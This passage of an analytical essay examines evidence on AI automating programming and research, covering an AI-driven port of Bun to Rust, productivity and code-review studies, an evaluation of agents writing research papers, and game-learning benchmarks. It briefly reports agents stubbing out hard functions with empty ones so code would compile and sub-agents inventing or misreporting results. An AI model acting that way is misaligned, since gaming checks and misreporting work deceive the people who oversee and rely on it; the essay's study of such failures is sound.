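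He did it in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the model wrote the answers into a guide. After a trial on three files, it translated all 1,448. For each file, one copy of the model wrote the translation, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies received the changes but not the first copy's reasoning. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once.

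None of the first draft ran. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. After fixing those, they worked through Bun's existing tests, and in two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms. The model's work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or roughly 31 cents per line of the original code.

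The copies made mistakes that Sumner had to notice. They ran commands that interfered with one another's unsaved work, and when he asked for code that compiled, they replaced difficult functions with empty ones. Each time, he changed the instructions for the whole process instead of repairing the code by hand.

Three engineers working for a year put in about 6,000 hours, some 500 times the 11.3-hour horizon that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 is a different model and may have a longer horizon, but surely not one of 6,000 hours. Fable 5 succeeded because the project could be split into thousands of small tasks, each of which could be checked. This supports Cotra's suggestion that some long software projects are really collections of short ones. But few projects begin with so much decided. The Zig program specified what the Rust program should do, down to its internal structure, and the tests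 didn't depend on either language, so the same tests could check both versions.

These tests made more than a million checks on each main operating system but missed 19 errors that users or developers found later. One error came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. The line ran in Zig, but Rust leaves out that kind of check when it builds a release. Sumner says the team has fixed all 19 errors.

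He has a conflict of interest, since Anthropic owns Bun, employs him and sells the model. Others can inspect the result, though. Willison searched the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust files, including parts of Bun, so the port is in everyday use.

### How much code AI writes

Companies like to report the share of their code that AI writes. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, an essay by a software engineer, mentions disputed reports of 90% at one leading AI developer. Independent estimates are lower. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the Python language and applied it to the work of 170,000 developers. It attributed 29% of the functions written in the United States to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*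 (2026) looked for traces of AI in the public projects of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, and by the end of its study period found them in 17% of pull requests. (A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review and merge into the program.)

These figures don't necessarily conflict. The first concerns one company's internal code, the second a single language in 2025, and the third counts only AI use that leaves a visible trace, so it is a minimum. None of them shows how much work AI saves. A reader of the Second Thoughts essay comments that AI writes more than 90% of his code and hasn't made him any faster, because writing code was a small part of his job. By Amdahl's law, if writing code takes a fifth of a programmer's time, automating all of it makes the programmer at most 1.25 times as fast.

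Self-reported productivity is no more reliable. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic employees told METR the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but the figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

### What happens to the extra code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of all pull requests to AI.

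He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, relative to coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months, to separate the effect of AI from other changes. Their preferred estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted the tools, and most of the gain came with months of further use. Other statistical methods gave smaller effects, some indistinguishable from zero. Developers also chose when to start, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case.

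The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which is evidence that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and human review became less common. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but that measure can't detect code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

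*Comprehension Audits* finds a similar pattern in public projects, where human review tends to decline as signs of automation increase. However, much of the difference comes from variation between contributors. AI-written pull requests typically got about 8 percentage points less review, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced the extra code written with AI tools through to finished products. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. It estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

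| Measure | Level after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the commit figure includes the latest generation of tools, agents that work alone, and the release figure doesn't. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for this generation because the agents can't release software. Without them, commits rose by about 140%. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because a developer might put more into each one.

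Demirer and colleagues conclude that human work at the later stages limits the whole process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, lower than the 0.5 Benjamin Jones used for research. In the two-task example from the discussion of bottlenecks, an elasticity of 0.25 means that unlimited code raises output by only 26% if people do no more of the other task. The closeness of this figure to 30% is not independent confirmation, because Demirer and colleagues derived the elasticity from the same drop between stages.

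The study also covers four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for internal use, where finding customers isn't a problem.

### Projects and tasks

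The essay from Second Thoughts offers a deeper reason why faster coding may not produce finished software correspondingly faster. Its author helped to write the program that became Google Docs, which took about one person-year, and later founded Scalyr, whose system for searching computer logs took roughly a hundred person-years. The first project needed little planning because three people could keep it all in their heads. The second required skills that the first had not. Engineers had to recognise from a month of faults that one change would prevent a whole category of them, and halfway through, after losing their largest customer, they had to rethink the product's purpose.

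On this view, a programmer who finishes a task also understands the problem a little better, and twenty such small lessons may show that the whole design is wrong. If a separate agent does each task and keeps no memory of it, nobody learns these lessons. The author concludes that AI won't have automated software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years. When the essay appeared, the best horizon was about two hours, and at one doubling every seven months it would have reached 100 person-years around 2035. Starting from 11.3 hours in mid-2026 and doubling every 131 days, it would get there in 2031. But if large projects need skills that small ones don't, the trend gives little reason to expect the later doublings to arrive on time.

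The best support for this objection comes from He and colleagues' comparison of old and new code. AI raised output by 44% in projects that began in 2022 or later, but by 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The unwritten lessons of past tasks matter most in old programs. The newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference. Naam's finding that horizons are shorter in real work also supports the objection.

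Demirer and colleagues' results fit the objection less closely than they first appear to, because their bottleneck is the people who review, polish and release software, and an agent with a perfect memory would still have to wait for them. The Bun port counts against the objection in its general form, since a project of several person-years turned out to be a bundle of tasks. This was possible because five years of earlier human work had already answered the questions that a new project would have to discover along the way.

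### The work that remains with people

Sumner's account gives a fair picture of the division of labour. He typed very little of the code, but he decided that the port was worth doing, chose to translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, and insisted that the new version keep the old structure. He watched the agents for most of the 11 days and rewrote their instructions when they went wrong. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running and that the agents hadn't skipped any.

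In ordinary companies, people also decide what customers need, maintain old systems, and refine products until someone wants to use them. They still do much of the code review, though less thoroughly than before. This is partly because they lack time, so the decline is weak evidence that machines have become good at judging code.

Cotra's test compares removing the AI with removing the people, and by that measure the company's programming is far from parity. If the preferred estimate of He and colleagues is right, giving up AI would have lost the company about a third of its pull requests in April 2026. Losing its engineers would probably have lost it nearly all of them, because the agents could write and review code but would have had nobody to tell them what to build. Coding on its own is much closer to parity, particularly where good tests already exist, and newer models may have automated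 more of the work since April. A company that wants to automate more could start by writing down what its older programs are supposed to do and building tests for them, which still requires the engineers who remember what the programs are for.

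## How far scientific research is automated

A researcher first has to find a question worth studying, whereas a programmer can often start from somebody else's specification. In the battery study described earlier, somebody chose to ask why this material degrades from among many possible questions. The team then has to design a study to answer the question, carry it out, check that the results are right, and judge whether the answer is worth publishing or pursuing. Real projects go back and forth between these stages. A surprising result can send the team back to the design, and a dull one can end the project.

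Most of the evidence on how much scientific research machines can do comes from AI research, which agents can do almost entirely on computers. Much of the evidence also comes from the companies that sell the agents. Outsiders have run fewer tests, but one covers nearly the whole process, from a question to a finished paper.

### Two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agents therefore couldn't have memorised the answers from training data or found them online. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data fed to a prediction model have changed in character, which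 can make its predictions unreliable. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, rented processors for experiments, and full access to the web. It could also start more copies of itself and send its drafts to AI reviewers. Both papers were clear rejections on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, with a 2 for the persona paper and a 1 for the paper on data tables.

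The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. The researchers only had to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the original deadline by a day, and ask for more readable versions of the papers. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators surveyed had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

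Both original authors who graded the papers saw similarities between the agents' hypotheses and their own early approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them when the results disappointed. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could exist and spent the remaining days supporting this claim. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the argument "proof by example", because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that all signals would fail.

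In a hypothetical case where a small, hurried test detects a real effect only 30% of the time, the agent would discard a good idea 70% of the time. A larger test that detects the effect 90% of the time would cut this to 10%. Both agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, so hasty testing left them with the least interesting ones.

Checks on the agents' work had mixed results. In five cases, copies working under the main agents invented or misreported results, and the main agents caught every one. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their evidence to make a paper more attractive. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it identified many of the faults that the human graders later considered fatal. But it listed them alongside many minor ones, and the two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather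 than starting again with a better design.

They did worst at judging what a publishable paper requires. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its reviewer rejected the paper again. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

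To test whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the failures, the researchers repeated the data-table question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Most of the failures recurred, though this agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It did find a real dataset whose character had changed, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

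Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers, as they disclose, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The original authors worked for months, and nobody gave a capable researcher the same six days for comparison. The rejections show that the agents' work fell short of a good conference paper, but not how the agents compare with a person working under the same limits. Still, the graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments and the reasoning, which more time would not obviously have fixed.

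Other AI-written papers have done better with ordinary reviewers. An earlier system, AI Scientist-v2, wrote three papers that were submitted to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Blind review avoids the graders' bias but is very inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

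### OpenAI's research intern

A month after Kirgis and colleagues released their results, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two results are compatible because Kirgis and colleagues used open-ended questions, which OpenAI's definition leaves to people. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

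OpenAI's own figures show that, over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the intern's successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Human interns need correcting too, so this doesn't disqualify the system, but part of the credit for those successes belongs to the supervisor. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. This probably excludes a lot of research whose value is hard to judge, which is where the agents in the shadow evaluation failed.

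Some of the effects are visible without a classifier. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped its sessions.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reads the same data much less favourably. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The length of task they completed with 80% reliability was about 15 minutes, and July's figure was close to the average for the first seven months of the year. Naam sees no sign in these data of the rapid growth in METR's time horizons.

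In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that success without human help had doubled since March on tasks of two to four hours, and nearly tripled on longer ones. METR's formula relating task length to success suggests that both OpenAI and Naam could be right, though their claims seem to conflict. The last two rows of the table apply that formula to OpenAI's figures, assuming that typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours.

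| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The agents became much more likely to complete a long task but remained unreliable on short ones. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, but the last figure is close to Naam's November estimate of 16 minutes for OpenAI, which he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may be due to researchers delegating different tasks.

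The relevant horizon depends on whether people check the work during the project. If a project has ten steps and an agent completes each one with 80% reliability, it completes all ten without a mistake only 11% of the time. If a supervisor catches each failure, the agent loses only the time needed to repeat the step. A system with OpenAI's October figures can therefore save a researcher a great deal of work and still be far from running a project on its own.

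### Who leads the work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, sorts AI research work into levels by how large a part Claude plays. At one of the higher levels, AL4, Claude leads the work while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Naam points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks, and that Anthropic recorded no task that Claude completed autonomously. Claude would then have collaborated on, without leading, roughly two thirds of the work.

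The main weakness of the index, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that the company's own models made the ratings. If the models always overstate Claude's role by the same amount, both figures are too high but the rise is real. The rise is in doubt if the bias changed, for example because people began to record less of their own work. A researcher may think about a problem for two days and then type a one-line request, so that Claude appears to do everything in the session record. Anthropic could test for this by having researchers rate a random sample of sessions without knowing which month they came from.

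Outsiders have had one close look at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds that progress roughly doubled, but warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to The Indian Express, METR found that much of the acceleration came from human researchers using the models as assistants, with some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make the findings harder to check, but argues that publishing the details could help others go faster.

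The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the bottleneck as Claude produces more code.

OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) summarises the answers. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, attributed every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said that the main idea was his own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea to people. The researchers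 were answering from memory and may find it hard to say who had an idea first, but the difference between the two models suggests that the division of labour is changing.

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement about single steps. According to gentic.news's summary of the company's June essay, Anthropic compared the next step a researcher chose during a session with the step a model would have taken. The best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This doesn't necessarily contradict the shadow evaluation, where agents showed poor judgement overall but made many sensible small decisions. They failed to notice that the whole project needed to start again, which a comparison of single steps would rarely test.

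OpenAI's surveys also give some evidence about parity, the point at which losing the AIs would harm a field more than losing the people. In one, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model, which is close to the comparison in OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI research. The Russian technology site iXBT describes a larger survey in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In that survey, 101 members of the research staff said what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power, whereas at parity they would rather lose the whole team. These researchers have some of the best agents available and still don't put them near parity, though the question is hypothetical and people judge their own productivity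 badly.

### Proofs that software can check

Mathematics allows a clearer test of some stages of research, because software can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. Proving and checking can then both be automated, provided someone confirms that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, by the unreleased model behind its claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The company warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, so mathematicians still have to check those results.

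The number of manuscripts is also a poor measure of ability because it leaves out failed attempts. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős run used a set of 68 open problems, chosen in advance and associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI solved two of them within a fixed budget. Solving 3% of the problems is a considerable achievement, since mathematicians had left them open, and a mathematician with a thousand such problems might be very glad of that rate. But the system failed on the other 66, though it might have solved more with a larger budget.

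Neither result provides much evidence about the other stages of research. Erdős had already chosen the questions in Epoch AI's test, and other mathematicians had stayed interested in them. If a system produces thousands of correct theorems, choosing the few that matter may become the slowest part of the work.

### Who discovered the enzyme

In laboratory science, it can be hard to establish what the AI contributed. Reuters reported on 23 September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel system of enzymes, the molecules that speed up chemical reactions in living things. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude.

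The group's account would change which stages of the research Claude can get credit for. If its members supplied the question and much of the evidence, Claude may have helped with the analysis, which is valuable but isn't the same as finding the system. If Claude reached the result without using their material, two groups made the same discovery, and the Copenhagen researchers still have four years of prior work. A record of what they gave Claude, and when, would help determine which happened.

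The case also shows why Kirgis and colleagues worked so hard to find unpublished questions. Answers to published ones could be in the training data or on the web. When scientists use a model every day, unpublished findings can also reach it through their conversations with it, so a result that appears in no journal may still not be new to the model.

### Whether automation follows checkability

Much of this evidence fits the explanation already given for programming, that automation goes furthest on tasks whose results can be checked. *A Bear Case*, a set of forecasts posted online, claims more strongly that reinforcement learning "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". Naam, who takes a milder view, expects superhuman performance where software can verify the results without waiting for people or the physical world, but thinks it may not carry over to judgement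 elsewhere.

Results on research tasks with a fixed target support claims that research is being automated. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. The automated alignment researchers built by Wen and colleagues in 2026 did more than reproduce known results. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and one of its problems is how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Experiments on this problem use a weak model in place of the people and measure how well its judgements can train a stronger one. Kirgis and colleagues describe how several agents worked on this in parallel, guided by a score for the stronger model's performance, and reportedly did better than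 a limited human comparison. But people had already chosen the problem and decided what would count as progress, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluation failed when they had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question.

OpenAI's success rates by type of work fit the explanation less well. The table combines figures from Infobae, iXBT and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows are broad categories that may include tasks from other rows.

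| Work that researchers delegated | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication, as a category | 69% |
| Analysis, as a category | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure, as a category | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

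Code for running models comes last in the table, though it should be among the easiest work to check, since engineers can measure whether it runs and how fast. Communication does much better despite being harder to check. Part of the reason may be that the coding tasks are longer or harder, or that the classifier is more likely to pass a mediocre summary than a program that crashes. A fair test would compare tasks that take people the same time and differ only in how easy they are to check, with people judging the results. Until somebody runs one, the table is evidence against the simple version of the explanation but can't rule it out.

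Mathematics gives a clearer counterexample. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while the Erdős run produced two solutions out of 68, even though people can check the answers in both cases. The people who wrote the FrontierMath problems already knew the answers, whereas nobody knew whether the available methods could solve the Erdős problems at all. Being able to check answers makes repeated attempts worthwhile, but the problems may still be too hard to solve.

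The explanation doesn't fully account for the shadow evaluation. The agents there had a check that gave the right verdict every time, but they couldn't turn a rejection into a better study. In the Bun port, by contrast, each compiler error showed the agents where to make a repair. A reviewer who writes that the data look hand-picked has identified a real fault, but the researcher still has to think of a different experiment. Automation seems to happen where checks also show what to do next. Such checks are common when carrying out a study but rare when designing one or judging its worth.

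This could change if developers found a reliable way to score research. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, expects AI research to follow mathematics, where models quickly went from failing at simple sums to proving new theorems. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his view that both fields contain many easy discoveries that reward great persistence. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer able to recognise good research could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning, and Karnofsky's PASTA depended on AI judges of this kind. The reviewers Kirgis and colleagues used rejected every draft by the Opus agents, but every draft was bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. A better test would be to give such reviewers a mixture of good and bad unpublished papers and see whether they rank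 them as experts do.

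## Games as a test of learning something new

The agents in the shadow evaluation could draw on a huge literature about their subject, so we can't tell from their rejection how well a model would cope with a subject nobody has written about. We can test this with few resources by using a newly invented game. The game's rules limit its scope, which makes it easier to study than the full complexity of reality, as *Learning to Play* (2026) observes. But "can play games" may describe several different abilities, and only some of them involve much learning.

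### Mastering a game and learning one

A system that masters a single game is as narrow as the chess computer Deep Blue, even if the game is much harder than chess. AlphaGo mastered Go, and later systems mastered the strategy video games *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II*. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* explains that reinforcement learning lets a system practise one game in simulation, sometimes millions of times.

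*Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) defines general game playing as interpreting the rules of a new game at runtime and learning to play it competently. The designers don't know in advance which game their program will play, so they can't rely on tuning it for one game. The program does receive the rules, whereas someone who opens an unfamiliar video game usually has to find out what the buttons do, which objects are dangerous, and sometimes what the goal is.

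A system that must learn an unseen game in about the time a person needs can practise only a limited amount. Without that limit, a developer could let a system practise a new game a million times and then claim that it can play new games.

### Togelius's argument about coding

Julian Togelius, who directs New York University's Game Innovation Lab, argued in a 2026 paper with several colleagues that AI is still very bad at this kind of learning. Popular Science quotes their prediction of "almost certain failure" for a language model given an unfamiliar game.

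NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises why researchers think AI struggles with unfamiliar games. Reinforcement learning produces systems that play well in the exact situations they trained on, but changing the colours or positions on the screen can make them fail. Planning programs, such as chess programs, are more general but need a fast, accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models are trained on a great deal of text but have had little practice at acting and observing the results. When they do well at a famous game, they often rely on a harness built for that game and perform much worse without it.

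Togelius and his colleagues argue that the same models are so good at programming because coding resembles a game with clear rules, well-defined goals and quick feedback from tests, and because developers have trained models on it extensively. Togelius calls coding a "well-behaved game", Smith reports in *NYU Researcher Explains Why AI Models Still Struggle to Play Video Games*. If this explanation is right, a model's skill at coding is weak evidence of general ability, much as Deep Blue's skill at chess was.

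This fits the evidence that automation has gone furthest where checks show what to do next. But the comparison with chess understates how broad programming is, because a program can control a robot, simulate a battery or play another game, while a chess move is useful only in chess. In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius discusses models that can write a playable game from a single prompt but can't play one. After adapting a long-running video game benchmark for language models, he said they "absolutely suck" at it.

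He and his colleagues propose testing whether a system can play and win the 100 most popular games on Steam, a large online shop for computer games, or on Apple's App Store. The system couldn't have trained on any of them, and it would get roughly as much playing time as a person needs, which might be tens of hours per game for a skilled player. They consider the problem very far from solved and say that nobody is seriously attempting it.

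The size of the gap depends on whether one measures experience in hours or in actions. Popular Science cites studies in which a curiosity-driven system needed about four million keyboard interactions, or some 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while people usually work out even completely new mechanics in under 10 hours. In hours, the system takes about four times as long. But it makes about 30 interactions a second. A person pressing two keys a second for 10 hours would make 72,000 key presses, so the system needs more than 50 times as many actions.

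The test would also need more rules before anyone could run it. Popular games have many online guides and videos, so a language model has probably read about most of the top 100 even if it has never played them. Games released after the model finished training would be fairer. Many games also have no clear way to win. Popular Science gives the example of *Red Dead Redemption*, in which individual missions have definite endings but much of the point is to live as a morally troubled outlaw.

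### A hundred rebuilt games

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a smaller test on the same principle in *AI GAMESTORE*, which they first published in February and have since revised. They began with the App Store's charts in 15 countries and 500 independent games from Steam, and kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They then used a language model to pick out games that they could rebuild as short JavaScript programs with a score, which left 100.

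Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the new versions. It corrected errors found by automatic tests, and members of the research team then played each game and told the model what to fix. Each game took about half an hour to make. People who compared clips of the copies and the originals rated the similarity of their mechanics at 85.6 out of 100, versus 16.8 for unrelated games.

The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played all 100 games three times. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the harness paused the game after every second of play. At each pause, the model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes, and returned its actions for the next second, divided into five steps. After 120 of these exchanges,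 the model had played for two minutes, the same as the human players.

The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. On 30% to 40% of the games, the models scored less than 1% of the median, and on most of the others they scored 10% to 30%. They beat the median player on a few easy games where it was enough to carry out a simple strategy quickly.

The 8.5% figure is a geometric mean, which gives very low scores a lot of weight, and Ying and colleagues counted anything below 1% as 1%. A model that scored 30% on 65 games and nothing on the other 35 would have an ordinary average of about 20%, but a geometric mean of 9.1% under their rule. With a minimum of 0.1%, its geometric mean would be 4.1%. The models clearly did far worse than people, but how much worse depends partly on an arbitrary minimum.

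Pausing the game gave the models a large advantage. They typically needed at least 20 minutes for two minutes of play, or about 10 seconds per exchange, so in real time they would have made about 12 decisions instead of 120. They still had to commit to five steps at once, which could have hurt them because they couldn't react within each second. But Ying and colleagues found nearly the same gap on puzzles and turn-based games, which don't require quick reactions. The models did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves.

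The test reproduced Togelius's paradox. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all 100 games with some human help, yet Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model from the same family, scored less than a tenth of the human median on them. However, the method restricts the test to games that a model can write in half an hour and a person can learn in two minutes, which excludes the long games that make up much of the Steam chart.

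All seven models date from 2025, and the fastest progress on unfamiliar games came later.

### How ARC-AGI-3 keeps score

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions on which GPT-6 Astra did so well, measures how efficiently a system learns. Its score for each level compares the number of actions the system took with the number people needed:

Score for a level = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², but never more than 1

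If people need 20 actions to finish a level and the AI takes 40, it scores (20 ÷ 40)², or 25%. If it takes 200, it scores 1%. If it takes 10, it scores 100%, because scores are capped so that an excellent result on one level can't make up for a bad result on another. A level that the AI never finishes scores 0%.

Because the score squares the ratio of human actions to the system's actions, a system that completes every level can score lower than one that fails half of them. A system that completes every level with twice as many actions as people averages 25%, while one that matches people on half of the levels and fails the rest averages 50%. A low average can therefore come from wasted actions or failed levels, and readers need the results for individual levels to tell which.

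The last column of the table shows how many actions would produce each published score if the system finished every level with the same efficiency. People can solve all of the games.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score | Actions, compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 14 times as many |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 1.8 times as many |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | 1.3 times as many |
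| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | about the same |

The first row comes from the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In the original version, the best score was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. At scores that low, the models were probably failing nearly all the levels, and the figure of 14 times is only an illustration of how far they were from human performance.

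The foundation published both of Astra's scores on the same day, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is neutral between companies and produces the result the foundation treats as the like-for-like figure. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's input. The model was the same in both tests, so the difference comes from the software around it.

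Managing the input could easily matter this much. Suppose a model discovers early in a game that touching a blue tile opens a door, and it needs this fact again a hundred actions later. If the harness has dropped the early part of the game from the input by then, the model has to explore again, and the extra actions lower its score substantially because the penalty is squared. Keeping the discovery in the input avoids this repeated exploration.

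The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals. The higher figure is more relevant to whether a working system can learn such games, since an employer would also use the best available harness, but only if OpenAI's features help with long tasks in general. If they suit these games particularly well, they resemble the game-specific software that Togelius complains about.

Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with "almost certain failure" on unseen games. Critics can still point out that developers may write any number of similar puzzles and train their models on them. The games would then be new to the models but of a familiar type, like the questions on an intelligence test that someone has practised for. ARC-AGI-3's scoring also counts actions but not the time or computing used between them, so a system can think for an hour before each move without losing points.

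### Writing a program to play the game

Systems that can write programs particularly benefit when thinking time isn't penalised. *Twin* (2026) describes a coding agent that approaches an unknown ARC-AGI-3 game by writing an executable model of the rules it has worked out so far. The agent can then test a plan in the model before trying it in the game.

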